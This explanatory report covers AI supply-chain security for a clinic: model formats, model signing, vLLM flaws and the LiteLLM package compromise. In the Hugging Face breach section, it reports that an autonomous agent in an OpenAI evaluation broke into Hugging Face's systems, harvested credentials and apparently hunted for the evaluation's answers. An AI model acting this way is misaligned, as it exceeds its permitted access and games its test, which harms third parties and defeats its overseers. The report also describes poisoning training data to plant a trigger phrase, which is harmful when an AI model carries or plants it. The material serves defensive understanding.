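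Kellas and colleagues note that independent auditors have examined the safetensors format. A program that reads safetensors files could still contain an ordinary bug, such as failing to check a length given in the header, but its developers could fix that without changing the format's purpose. GGUF, which llama.cpp uses, also stores data in a fixed layout. Two other common formats, ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel, however, permit some operations that an attacker could abuse, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks that used them.

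Choosing safetensors protects the clinic only if its software loads the safetensors file. Publishers who convert a model often leave the old pickle version in the repository for older programs, and some software may load that one instead. If there is only a pickle version, somebody has to load it once to convert it, preferably on an isolated machine with no patient data or passwords.

Scripts in the repository are a separate danger. Hive Security, a security blog, describes a fake copy of OpenAI's privacy-filter model that reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list within 18 hours and recorded over 244,000 downloads. It used OpenAI's description word for word. A script in the repository, `loader.py`, fetched commands from a remote server and installed a program that stole information from Windows machines. Only people who ran the script on Windows were exposed, so the download figure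 does not measure the number of victims. Hive Security says the full impact is unknown.

The format of the weights made no difference in that case. Some model-loading libraries have a `trust_remote_code` setting that lets them run Python code from a repository. The clinic should leave it off unless someone has read the code. The clinic also needs a way to verify that a folder came from OpenAI.

### Signing a model

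Speakers from Google, Nvidia and the security firm HiddenLayer proposed signing models to a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation. Maruseac and White (2024) report in *Spotlight on the OpenSSF AI/ML Working Group* that the members voted unanimously to set up a group to develop the idea. Version 1.0 of the resulting software came out on 4 April 2025. It handles models of any format or size, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025).

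1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model folder, including the settings. It can also divide files into pieces, called shards, and hash each piece, as Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation explains.
2. It puts the hashes in a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. It signs the whole manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model files stay as they were. A publisher can sign with its own long-lived key or through Sigstore, an open-source signing service. Sigstore checks the publisher's login to an existing account and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that identity.
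4. If the publisher uses Sigstore, the service records the signature in a public log. People can add entries to this log but cannot remove or rewrite them.
5. The user's software checks that the signature is valid, that it belongs to the expected publisher and that the log contains it. It then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

The fourth step deals with an attack in which one customer receives a different model from everybody else. The log stops a second version from staying secret, but Google's (2025) claim that it makes the attack impossible seems slightly too strong. Somebody who controls a publisher's account could sign a second version, and the log would then hold two valid entries. The log will not help publishers much if they never check it, so PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the project's page on the Python package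 index, tells publishers to watch it for entries under their own names.

### One changed weight file

Suppose the clinic's model consists of four files, and someone changes one number in the second weight file after the publisher signed the model. The hashes below are invented and shortened; real ones have 64 characters.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the clinic's copy | Match? |
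|---|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | 4e1f… | 4e1f… | Yes |
| `tokenizer.json` | b7a0… | b7a0… | Yes |
| `weights-1.safetensors` | 19cd… | 19cd… | Yes |
| `weights-2.safetensors` | 83f2… | d65b… | No |

If the second weight file differs from the original in just one place, its hash is completely different, even if the file is several gigabytes long, and verification fails for the whole model.

The attacker could replace 83f2 with d65b in the manifest. But the publisher signed the manifest with 83f2 in it, so the signature would no longer be valid. The attacker could then sign the new manifest under another name. That signature would be mathematically valid, and the clinic would catch the fraud only if it had set the expected publisher's name in its software. The clinic should not copy that name from the model's page on the hub, because an attacker who can replace the weights may be able to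 edit the page too.

An attacker can also swap in a genuine weight file from an older version of the same model. If the publisher had signed each file separately, every signature would still be valid. A signature on the whole list of files exposes the mismatch. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* likewise argues that signing each file separately suits machine-learning models badly, as does treating the whole model as one large file.

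The simplest attack is to delete the signature. If the clinic accepts unsigned models, it will load the altered one, so signing protects only users who reject unsigned models. An attacker who takes over the publisher's signing account can pass every check, though the log will still contain an entry that the publisher can find.

A signature does not replace the earlier checks. The signing software accepts any format, including pickle, and a signed pickle file can still run code, although the clinic would know who signed it.

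### Who signs today

NVIDIA uses the OpenSSF format to sign all the models it hosts itself in NGC, its catalogue of AI software. HiddenLayer reports that Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, is also adopting the format. At an OpenSSF event in September 2025, a Google engineer who leads the working group said signed models were already in use at Kaggle and NVIDIA. These accounts all come from organisations that helped to build the system. They show that signing works at the scale of a large catalogue, but nobody seems to have published a count of signed models on Hugging Face to compare with the counts of pickle files.

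Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a design for automatic signing, in which PyTorch or TensorFlow would sign a model whenever a training program saved it, and hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle would verify signatures at upload. A hub could also sign any model that arrived without a signature, but its signature would show only that the file had not changed since the hub received it, not who trained the model. The signature would also be worth little if someone broke into the hub's signing system.

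For now, the clinic should expect many models to be unsigned. It can compute the hashes itself when it first downloads a model and compare them with the hashes of each later download. This will reveal a change but cannot show that the first copy was genuine.

### Behaviour trained into the weights

Suppose someone slips examples into the training data that teach the clinic's model to overlook any name following a certain rare phrase. Training stores this behavior in the same weights as the model's useful skills. The publisher, unaware of this, saves the model as safetensors and signs it. A scanner finds no code because the file contains none. The clinic's hashes match the manifest, and the signature is valid because the publisher did sign these weights. Maruseac and White describe the purpose of signing as protecting a model's integrity after training, but this model was already compromised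 by the time training ended.

A mistake in finding names would ordinarily be a model flaw, meaning unwanted behaviour that may not break any security policy. A planted trigger is arguably also a vulnerability, because the clinic's policy surely forbids letting a stranger decide which names stay in the letters. But no file-format check can detect a trigger, and there is no established way to find one reliably by examining the model's millions of weights.

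The clinic can help catch common errors by running the model on letters in which staff have already marked the names and counting how many it misses. This test probably won't reveal a rare trigger phrase. If the phrase occurs in one letter out of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 letters has about a 1% chance of including it.

Some vendors offer more general tests. In Security Magazine, Rohit Valia, who runs the AI security company Tumeryk, argues that organisations should test models from public hubs for changes in behaviour as well as flaws in code. This is sensible, but his claim that a "trust score" can verify that nobody has altered a model is harder to accept, because a score can show only changes in what the test measures. Comparing file hashes can show whether the file has changed at all.

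Intel's Atlas project instead records signed information about each stage of a model's life, from preparing the data to running the finished model. The clinic could use these records to find out which dataset the publisher used. It could not learn from them that the dataset contained planted examples, but if someone discovered the problem later, the records would help identify the affected models, much as a bill of materials does for software packages.

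### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Users who rely on the hub's scan results, and on the names and files it displays, have to trust Hugging Face, the company that runs it. In July 2026 an intruder broke into the company's internal systems by a route that resembles a pickle attack. A hostile dataset exploited two weaknesses in how the company's servers automatically process uploaded datasets. According to the company's later timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces in part, the first weakness exposed server files, including passwords and access tokens, and the second let the intruder run code.

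From there, the intruder collected credentials for cloud services and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also got into the company's source code management systems. In the disclosure, dated 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but could not identify who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the incident had arisen during an evaluation of its own models, in which an agent had to find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face believes the agent guessed that the hub might hold the evaluation's answers and tried to steal them.

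The customer content that the intruder reached fits that explanation. Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to the evaluation's challenges and solutions. The only customer records the intruder read were technical data about searches. The company found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It also checked its published packages and container images, which are ready-made bundles of software for servers, and reported them clean.

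These findings are reasonably strong. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions from 9 to 13 July, partly from logs the agent had left on an outside server, and Hugging Face worked with outside forensic specialists. An agent searching for answers also had little reason to tamper with other people's models. However, the commentary *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no unauthorised package does not show that the intruder could not have published one. An intruder with similar access and a different aim might have tried to replace a popular model.

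If that had happened, the hub's own checks would have been weak evidence, because someone with enough control of the site could change a file along with the hash and scan result beside it. A signature the publisher made elsewhere would still reveal the change, as would a hash the clinic had recorded in June. Users with neither had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

The company advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* describes an earlier incident in which the company suspected that someone had obtained secrets belonging to applications on Spaces. Someone who steals a publisher's token may not need to break into the hub, because a token with upload rights is enough to post a new version of a model under the publisher's name.

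### A new owner for the hub

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* breaks this down into $11.9 billion for the company and about $1 billion in shares to retain staff. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised the hub would stay open to models from every developer. Nvidia also said it would not push users towards its own hardware.

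Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face still needs regulators' approval. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) relayed news on 28 October that the US Department of Justice was inquiring about the deal. Officials had asked whether it would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The report relies on two unnamed sources, and such an inquiry may not lead to any action.

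Huang's resignation in November raised questions about the purchase, but Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* still gave the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Faces Capitol Hill* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he was back in the post by the end of the month. Promises about how the hub will operate are less reliable when they depend so heavily on one executive.

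A change of owner does not affect the hashes or signatures of existing models, but the owner will decide which scanners the hub runs, how prominently it displays their warnings and whether publishers have to sign their models. Nvidia already signs its own models in NGC and might improve security by bringing the practice to the much larger hub. It also has more than 500 models on Hugging Face, so it would be applying the hub's security rules to both its own models and its competitors'.

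Organisations can reduce their dependence on the hub by keeping their own copies of models. Kellas and colleagues mention that some companies already download models through internal mirrors. With a mirror, the clinic could keep using a model it had checked even if the hub went offline or changed its rules. It would also need to follow the publisher's announcements, because a mirror will keep supplying a bad model after the hub has removed it.

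## vLLM: handling vulnerability reports in an open-source project

Even if the model file is genuine and harmless, the clinic depends on the engine that runs it, and that engine has to read whatever users send. Serious bugs can arise when the engine handles several users' requests together or spreads a large model over several machines. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists a flaw that could, under certain conditions, copy part or all of one user's answer into another user's response. At the clinic, that could put one patient's details in another patient's summary.

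Unlike Ray's developers, who disputed that they had a vulnerability, vLLM's maintainers accepted the flaws described here. The maintainers had difficulty fixing the flaws completely and telling the right people in time.

### Who hears about a flaw first

vLLM follows the usual steps of coordinated disclosure. According to vLLM's *Vulnerability Management*, a team of four people handles the private reports, which arrive through a form on GitHub, and publishes the advisories there. The team aims to leave as little time as possible between the first public information about a flaw and the release that repairs it.

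The documentation for version 0.8.0 listed two team members. The team now has four, and two of them, Russell Bryant and Huzaifa Sidhpurwala, have used Red Hat email addresses for this work. They bring experience in handling security reports. But Red Hat sells products that contain vLLM, and its staff probably learn of most flaws before its competitors do.

The team grades each flaw by severity, roughly in line with its CVSS score. The lowest grade, which often corresponds to a score below 4.0, covers problems such as side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues like timing. For flaws graded moderate or higher, the team may warn some organisations privately, typically a few days before the release, so they can prepare their own updates. *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project* (Sidhpurwala, 2025) announced this arrangement and limited it to distributors of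 open-source operating systems. A copy of the policy in a fork of the project also admits organisations that ship or use vLLM, with the team judging each application separately, but this copy may differ from the current version.

The clinic could apply under those wider terms, but so could thousands of other users. Each new member makes a leak more likely, so the team has a reason to refuse most applicants. The clinic will probably learn about a flaw on the same day as everyone else, including attackers.

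### One flaw and three repairs

In autumn 2025, Omri Fainaro and Bary Levy of the AXION Security Research Team reported a serious flaw in vLLM (CVE-2025-62164). It concerned prompt embeddings, a feature that lets users send arrays of numbers representing a text in place of the text itself.

When one of these arrays is mostly zeros, PyTorch can store it in sparse form, as a list of the non-zero values and their positions. To use it, PyTorch creates a full array of zeros and writes each value into its place. Suppose the full array has 1,000 places and the user's list puts a value at position 5,000,000. PyTorch can check for impossible positions, but leaves the check off by default for speed, and vLLM had not turned it on. PyTorch would then write the value into memory used for something else. This could crash the engine, and an attacker who chose the right values and positions might be able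 to run code on the server. The attack relied on invalid positions, so a loader that only restricted which functions a pickle file could call would not necessarily have stopped it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 October 2025 | vLLM 0.11.0 comes out with the flaw, which 0.10.2 also had |
| 7 October | GitHub reserves the CVE number |
| 19 November | vLLM 0.11.1 turns prompt embeddings off by default |
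| 20 November | vLLM's team publishes its advisory |
| 21 November | GitHub publishes the CVE record |
| 19 December | vLLM 0.13.0 adds a check on the positions |
| 8 January 2026 | A second advisory explains that the first fix was insufficient |
| 20 June | VulnCheck issues a separate number, CVE-2026-56340, for the remaining flaw |
| 13 August | GitHub publishes CVE-2026-73557, a way around the check, fixed in 0.26.0 |

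The researchers had presumably made their report by 7 October, so at least 43 days passed before users could install a fix. The dates come mainly from the CVE Program's *VLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025), GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025) and vLLM's release history (2026). The fix was small, and most of the delay may have had little to do with it. vLLM published no releases between 4 October and 19 November, when version 0.11.1 came out with 1,456 changes from 449 contributors, including a new default version of PyTorch. Operators who wanted only the security fix had to accept all the other changes or copy the fix into an older version by hand. The highlights in the release notes did not mention security, so anyone who read them on the first day had no particular reason to upgrade quickly.

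Turning the feature off was a good emergency measure. Most operators probably never use prompt embeddings, and the new default protected them as soon as they upgraded. Ray's developers took years to make a comparable change. But the November record described the flaw as patched in 0.11.1, even though operators who turned the feature back on were still exposed. GitHub Advisory Database's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* (2026) corrected this in January, 20 days after the better fix became available. The notes for 0.13.0 had listed the change as "additional protection", so readers had little reason to think the earlier protection was incomplete.

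Scanners that relied on CVE records would have missed the remaining flaw in versions 0.11.1 to 0.12.0 for longer, until VulnCheck assigned it a separate CVE number in June, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026). GitHub's database had flagged those versions since January, so a scanner using it could disagree with one using CVE records about the same server for more than five months.

The new check also had a gap. A single setting turns PyTorch's check on or off for the whole running program. vLLM turned the check on, converted an array and then restored the previous setting, which works if the program converts one array at a time. But one chat request can contain several arrays, and vLLM may process them at the same time. The first conversion to finish can turn the check off just before another begins, and a malformed array then gets through unchecked. According to the CVE Program's *vLLM*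 (2026), this affected versions from a 0.20.2 pre-release until 0.26.0, again only where the operator had enabled prompt embeddings.

It was also unclear how severe the flaws were. GitHub scored the original flaw 8.8, assuming that an attacker needed basic access to the server. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the same route as unauthenticated, which alone would raise the CVSS score to 9.8. Either assumption may be right for a particular installation, because only some operators check users' keys before a request reaches the engine. For the flaw that remained after 0.11.1, GitHub kept the score at 8.8, whereas NIST counted only the risk of a crash. CISA found no exploitation of the original flaw when it assessed the record on 24 November 2025.

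### ShadowMQ: the same mistake in several engines

Earlier in 2025, vLLM's maintainers had dealt with a different, recurring flaw. vLLM sent some traffic between machines through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and packed the messages with pickle. As a result, anyone who could send a message to the right port could run code on the receiving machine.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-29783* (2025) describes a flaw in vLLM's connection to Mooncake, a separate system for moving data between machines. The advisory came out on 19 March. On 8 April, GitHub reserved CVE-2025-32444 for a second flaw in the same connection, and the maintainers published its advisory three weeks later. This flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, partly because the affected ports listened on every network the machine was attached to. Only installations that used Mooncake were affected. The CVE Program's *vLLM Vulnerable to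 Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025) lists 0.8.5 as the first fixed version. In May, Oligo, the firm that had exposed the ShadowRay attacks, disclosed a third flaw, CVE-2025-30165, in the messaging code of vLLM's older engine.

Oligo had first noticed the pattern in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. The code used `recv_pyobj()`, a ZeroMQ function for Python that receives a message and immediately unpacks it with pickle. The researchers then searched other inference engines and found nearly identical code in several of them. They named the pattern ShadowMQ. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, published in November 2025, describes the whole history.

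| Software | Date of repair | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a text format for data |
| vLLM | May 2025 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Required each message to carry a code computed with a secret key |
| Modular's Max Server | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format |
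| SGLang | Incomplete in November 2025 | Made partial fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | None by November 2025 | Left the flaw in this research software |

The vulnerable file in SGLang began with a comment saying it was adapted from vLLM. Modular's developers had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo has strong evidence of copying in these projects but weaker evidence for the others. Programmers at Meta and NVIDIA could have chosen the same convenient function independently, especially since Oligo says documentation rarely warns about it. If so, reviewing copied files would have caught only some of the cases, and a clear warning in ZeroMQ's documentation might have prevented more.

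Meta's repair in October 2024 could not fix the other engines. When several engines install the same library, its maintainers can fix it once and the engines' users can upgrade. Fixing an original file does not update copies of it, so SGLang's developers would have had to notice vLLM's advisory, remember where their file came from and write their own repair. Ordinary tools would have helped little, because a software bill of materials normally lists packages and would not record files copied from other projects. CVE-2025-30165 was assigned to vLLM, so a scanner would not have reported it on a server that ran only SGLang.

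One project's patch also would not always have suited another. Replacing pickle with JSON removes the danger at its source but requires changing every program that sends or receives the messages. NVIDIA's secret key keeps strangers out, though someone who stole it might still be able to send a harmful message. It was also unclear how urgent a fix was, since The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives two severity scores for Meta's original flaw, 6.3 and 9.3. Developers elsewhere who saw only the lower one might reasonably have ignored the flaw.

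Each public fix showed attackers what to look for in the remaining engines. vLLM and NVIDIA fixed theirs about seven months after Meta's patch. Oligo reports thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet, some clearly on production inference servers. Oligo searched for ZeroMQ's opening message, which many unrelated programs also send, so the total does not show how many machines were vulnerable.

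### When reports come from AI tools

Oligo's researchers themselves compared the engines. A language model can now do much of this searching, and someone with little security experience can send the results to a project in minutes.

At first, most AI-generated vulnerability reports were worthless. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, ended their bug bounty, which paid for valid reports, because they received so many bad AI-generated ones. Aniszczyk and colleagues saw the quality improve markedly a few months into 2026. This did not reduce maintainers' work, because a plausible report takes longer to check than an obviously false one. Hackaday, a technology site, reported that by November Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, was finding several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it had once found a few a year.

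Many good vulnerability reports now duplicate one another. Aniszczyk and colleagues describe a dozen people finding one problem at about the same time, so maintainers must work out which reports are new. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography in Red Hat's Linux distribution, reported that independent groups using language models had sent his team the same issue while the first report was still under embargo. Lang's account is credible because he handles such reports, but he gives no count of the duplicates.

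Reliable figures on the share of valid reports would help settle how much of a burden this is. In an exchange on oss-security, a public mailing list for open-source security, the company ROI AI said it had sent about a dozen findings to one large project and that nobody had called any of them invalid or duplicate. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that this silence proved little, because many maintainers had probably stopped answering bad AI-generated reports. Neither gave a rate of valid reports, and ROI AI was defending its own business.

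Maintainers are changing what they ask for in vulnerability reports. The guide by Aniszczyk and colleagues recommends that a report include a working demonstration, the affected code and an explanation of how an attacker would use the flaw. A project may also require a proposed patch. Researchers should say whether they used AI and supply tests that would reveal the flaw if it came back. Such a test might have helped with CVE-2025-62164, because sending the malformed array to vLLM 0.11.1 with prompt embeddings switched on would have shown the maintainers that the flaw was still there.

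The guide also suggests that maintainers use AI to sort reports and find duplicates. Bachmeyer objects that a model could discard a genuine report, and that the model sorting the reports may be the same one that generated a report of a nonexistent flaw. The objection is strongest when a model can reject reports without human review. Grouping likely duplicates is safer, because a maintainer can compare the reports and undo a mistake.

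### The case for ending embargoes early

In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote on oss-security that he was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. Bachmeyer defended the idea, arguing that if two honest researchers can find the same bug within weeks, a criminal can too, and will not report it. Bachmeyer added that secrecy slows the repair, because fewer people can work on it and the maintainers have to keep their discussion and testing private.

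Alan Coopersmith, an Oracle engineer, wrote that maintainers facing similar floods of reports seemed to agree. He pointed to the Linux kernel's published policy on security bugs and to a presentation on the DNS servers BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS. These are large projects with experienced security teams, so their position matters. It may suit smaller projects less well, because a team that needs a month to write a fix gains little if more people know about the flaw.

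Some organisations that find flaws are shortening their disclosure deadlines. Project Zero used to give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then waited 30 more days after the patch so that users could install it. Hackaday reports that the team is dropping the extra 30 days and will publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a fix exists. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. For reports it makes from January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for others. Both cite the speed of AI bug finding as the reason.

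Under Anthropic's new limit, a finder who had reported CVE-2025-62164 on 7 October 2025 could have published it on 6 November, 13 days before vLLM released any fix. vLLM's later release schedule would have made the deadline much easier to meet. Between 20 January and 15 May 2026, it published 15 releases, about one every eight days, with a longest gap of three weeks. A release containing only the fix would be even quicker.

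### What users lose without one

ROI AI argued on the mailing list that private reports let maintainers work at their own pace, while public ones add pressure and help attackers. Bachmeyer suspected that he was arguing with an automated marketing account, but the argument does not depend on who made it. Publishing a flaw before there is a patch reveals it to every attacker, whereas a rediscovery may reveal it to only one.

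An embargo mostly gives developers and distributors time, since the clinic's work starts only when the advisory appears. If Red Hat and the cloud providers have prepared their updates by then, the clinic can install an update that day. Otherwise, it has to wait while attackers study the published details.

Installing patches in a hurry is risky. According to Hackaday, Reuters reported in November 2026 that experts and US officials blamed a flood of rushed patches for recent outages at airlines and banks. Hackaday's own example, a worldwide failure of Microsoft 365, is a weak one, because the faulty change had been running for more than three months before it caused trouble. VulnCheck counted 100,000 CVEs published that year, of which 1,363, or about 1.4%, were known to have been exploited. A hospital that rushed to install every patch would therefore take many risks to prevent relatively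 few attacks.

### The broken embargoes of October and November 2026

Several embargoes failed that autumn. Details of php2shell, a flaw in the PHP programming language, appeared on the discussion site Hacker News a day early, so PHP's developers had to rush their release. The security company Akamai complained that a researcher had published a reconstruction of the bug before the patch existed, and that attempts to exploit it began before most administrators knew they needed to patch. Hackaday noted that nobody had yet demonstrated a complete attack, so the harm may have been smaller than feared. At about the same time, a batch of Linux kernel bugs went to a public mailing list instead of the private one.

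The third case involved EDK II, open-source code that nearly every maker of computer firmware builds on. Researchers had found a 16-year-old flaw that could let an attacker take over a machine while it started up over a network. They planned to wait until January 2027 to disclose it because so many manufacturers had to prepare updates. One manufacturer, AMI, published its fix in a public code repository months early, which left EDK II's maintainers little choice but to release an advisory.

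On 17 November the research firm Calif, which had also handled php2shell, announced that a flaw in Java had leaked. Oracle and the OpenJDK project published fixes that afternoon. They could hardly have done so if they had only learned of the flaw that morning, so the embargo was useful even though it ended early. Many users still had a lot of work to do, because Java is often bundled with other software and they had to replace each copy.

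The known causes of these failures were a leak, a message sent to the wrong list and a fix published too soon, all of which could have happened before language models existed. Hackaday does not attribute any of the failures to a second researcher finding the same bug with AI. In 2018, the embargo on the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws also ended six days early. These cases are good evidence that secrets shared among many companies get out. The evidence that AI makes rediscovery common comes instead from maintainers such as Lang and from the organisations changing their deadlines.

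Both kinds of evidence favour shorter embargoes, but the php2shell case shows the risk of having none. A reasonable rule for a project like vLLM would be to prepare a small fix quickly, warn distributors a few days before publishing it, and publish at once if the flaw leaks or attacks begin. Firmware needs longer embargoes because each manufacturer has to adapt the fix, though the EDK II case shows how hard it is to keep such a fix private.

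Fairness matters as well as speed when disclosing vulnerabilities. During the Heartbleed disclosure in 2014, a few companies received early notice and then advertised that they were already safe, while Linux distributions had no time to prepare. vLLM largely avoids this problem by starting its early-warning list with distributors of open-source operating systems, since each of them passes the fix to many users.

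### SAFE: a proposal to share incidents in confidence

Coordinated disclosure deals with a flaw in a particular product. It has no regular way to collect what companies learn when an attack or near miss shows that their safeguards failed. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a plan to collect these lessons for AI systems. SAFE stands for Shared AI Findings Exchange. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including NVIDIA, Red Hat and Hugging Face, wrote the first draft.

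Organisations would report incidents and near misses to SAFE in confidence. SAFE would notify anyone else affected, look for safeguards that failed repeatedly and publish advice, including reusable tests and detection rules. It is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes voluntary, confidential reports of safety problems from people in aviation. The drafters want independent governance so that no single company controls the findings, and they intend the same process to cover open and proprietary systems.

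A body like this might have noticed ShadowMQ's pattern sooner if several companies had reported attacks through the same kind of messaging port. It would have been less useful before any attack, because the evidence was then in the source code, which Oligo found by reading it. Confidentiality may conflict with prompt warnings. A company that learns of an incident elsewhere may be able to guess who suffered it, and every organisation warned about an unpatched flaw could leak it. SAFE would not override existing legal duties, so a company could not use a confidential report to avoid telling a regulator.

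When the Linux Foundation announced the plan on 4 August 2026, SAFE was a draft open for public comment, and the organisers were still asking developers, cloud providers and researchers how it should work. The announcement did not offer companies a service for reporting incidents.

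## LiteLLM: a compromised package and the search for who had installed it

The flaws in vLLM were mistakes, which its maintainers fixed in new releases. In March 2026, attackers published two releases of LiteLLM, the gateway program, that contained password-stealing software. Users who upgraded the day these releases came out were more likely to install the malicious software than users who did not upgrade.

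### One gateway, many keys

LiteLLM gives applications one interface to many language models. OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers each have their own request format and issue their own keys. A programmer writes a request once, and LiteLLM translates it for the provider the application has chosen. Trend Micro, a security company, notes that LiteLLM also spreads requests between providers and logs them. Programmers either install it as a library inside their own application or run it as a proxy, a separate server that handles model requests for a whole organisation.

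If the clinic used several outside models, its proxy would need a key for each. It would also handle the text of every letter and probably store a database password and credentials for a cloud account. A thief who broke into the proxy could charge model use to the clinic and perhaps reach its other systems. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* (2026) describes the model keys and gateway settings exposed in the March attack as credentials to an organisation's entire AI stack.

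### How LiteLLM lost control of its releases

The attack began with Trivy, an open-source program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a compromised version of Trivy, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes each release, installed Trivy to run a security scan.

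In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the chief executive and chief technology officer of the company behind LiteLLM, identify three weaknesses that turned this into a compromise of LiteLLM. First, the pipeline did not fix which version of Trivy it would accept. Second, all its steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for the publishing step. Third, those secrets included a long-lived token for uploading packages to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which most Python programmers install software.

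Correcting any one of these might have prevented the theft. Pinning Trivy's version would have kept the compromised scanner out, and separate environments would have kept the token away from it. This explanation is still the company's best understanding rather than a finished forensic report. However, PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy.

### Two releases on 24 March

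The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC. Its hidden code ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy component. Thirteen minutes later they uploaded 1.82.8, which also included a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the hidden code ran even if no program loaded LiteLLM.

Both versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and files where programmers keep secrets. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that 1.82.8 encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. The malware also tried to install a lasting backdoor. Where it found credentials for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, it tried to spread to the rest of the cluster.

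A bug in the malware led to its discovery. The malicious file started another copy of Python, which ran the file again, so the copies kept multiplying. At FutureSearch, an AI company, an engineer's laptop filled with about 11,000 processes and he had to force it to restart. He investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which at first attributed the processes to ordinary programming tools and explicitly ruled out malware. He kept asking, and at 11:40 he and Claude Code found the malicious file inside LiteLLM. He confirmed that PyPI was still distributing it and emailed PyPI at 11:58. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces his conversation with Claude Code.

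Someone then tried to suppress the news. By 13:03 the LiteLLM owner's account had closed the public GitHub report as "not planned", and hundreds of automated accounts had flooded it with comments. Anyone who checked the project's issue page that afternoon could have concluded that no problem had been confirmed.

### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the exposure as about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, with PyPI blocking both versions at 11:25. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours.

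PyPI's figure is the most credible. PyPI runs the site, and the 46-minute estimate conflicts with FutureSearch's own earlier account, in which the engineer downloaded a fresh copy of the malware at 11:58. PyPI also says the first user report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Counting from 10:39, that is 11:58, when the engineer sent his email, and PyPI's figure puts the block at about 13:11.

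LiteLLM advised people checking old records to look for installations between 10:39 and 16:00, which covers every estimate. But the volunteer-contributed search scripts on the same page stopped at 12:44 by default. Unless the user changed that setting, the scripts would have missed build jobs that started in the 27 minutes before PyPI blocked the package.

It also explains most of the difference between the download counts. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in its shorter window, and about two-thirds were of 1.82.8. PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole attack. Neither figure measures the number of victims, because one automated build system may download the same package many times a day, and 1.82.7 did nothing on machines that never loaded the proxy.

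### When updating is the wrong advice

LiteLLM has also had ordinary vulnerabilities, for which updating was the right advice. One let an attacker get past the proxy's login check by altering part of a web request. LiteLLM told users to move to version 1.84.0 or later, and organisations that did so quickly were exposed to attack for less time.

The opposite advice applied to the March releases. Systems that automatically fetched the newest version were exposed, while those still running 1.82.6 were safe. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) nevertheless records the incident in the same form as a vulnerability, with 1.82.7 as the first affected version and 1.82.8 as the last. This helps scanners find the package, but a patch team could easily conclude, wrongly, that changing the version solves the problem.

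Removing the package stops the malware from running whenever Python starts, but it doesn't recover stolen passwords and may leave a backdoor that the malware installed elsewhere. Datadog Security Labs therefore advises assuming that every machine that installed either version has exposed all its credentials, and checking for unusual network traffic as well as for the package. At the clinic, this would mean replacing the keys for every model provider, the database password and any other credentials the machine could read.

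### The second compromise

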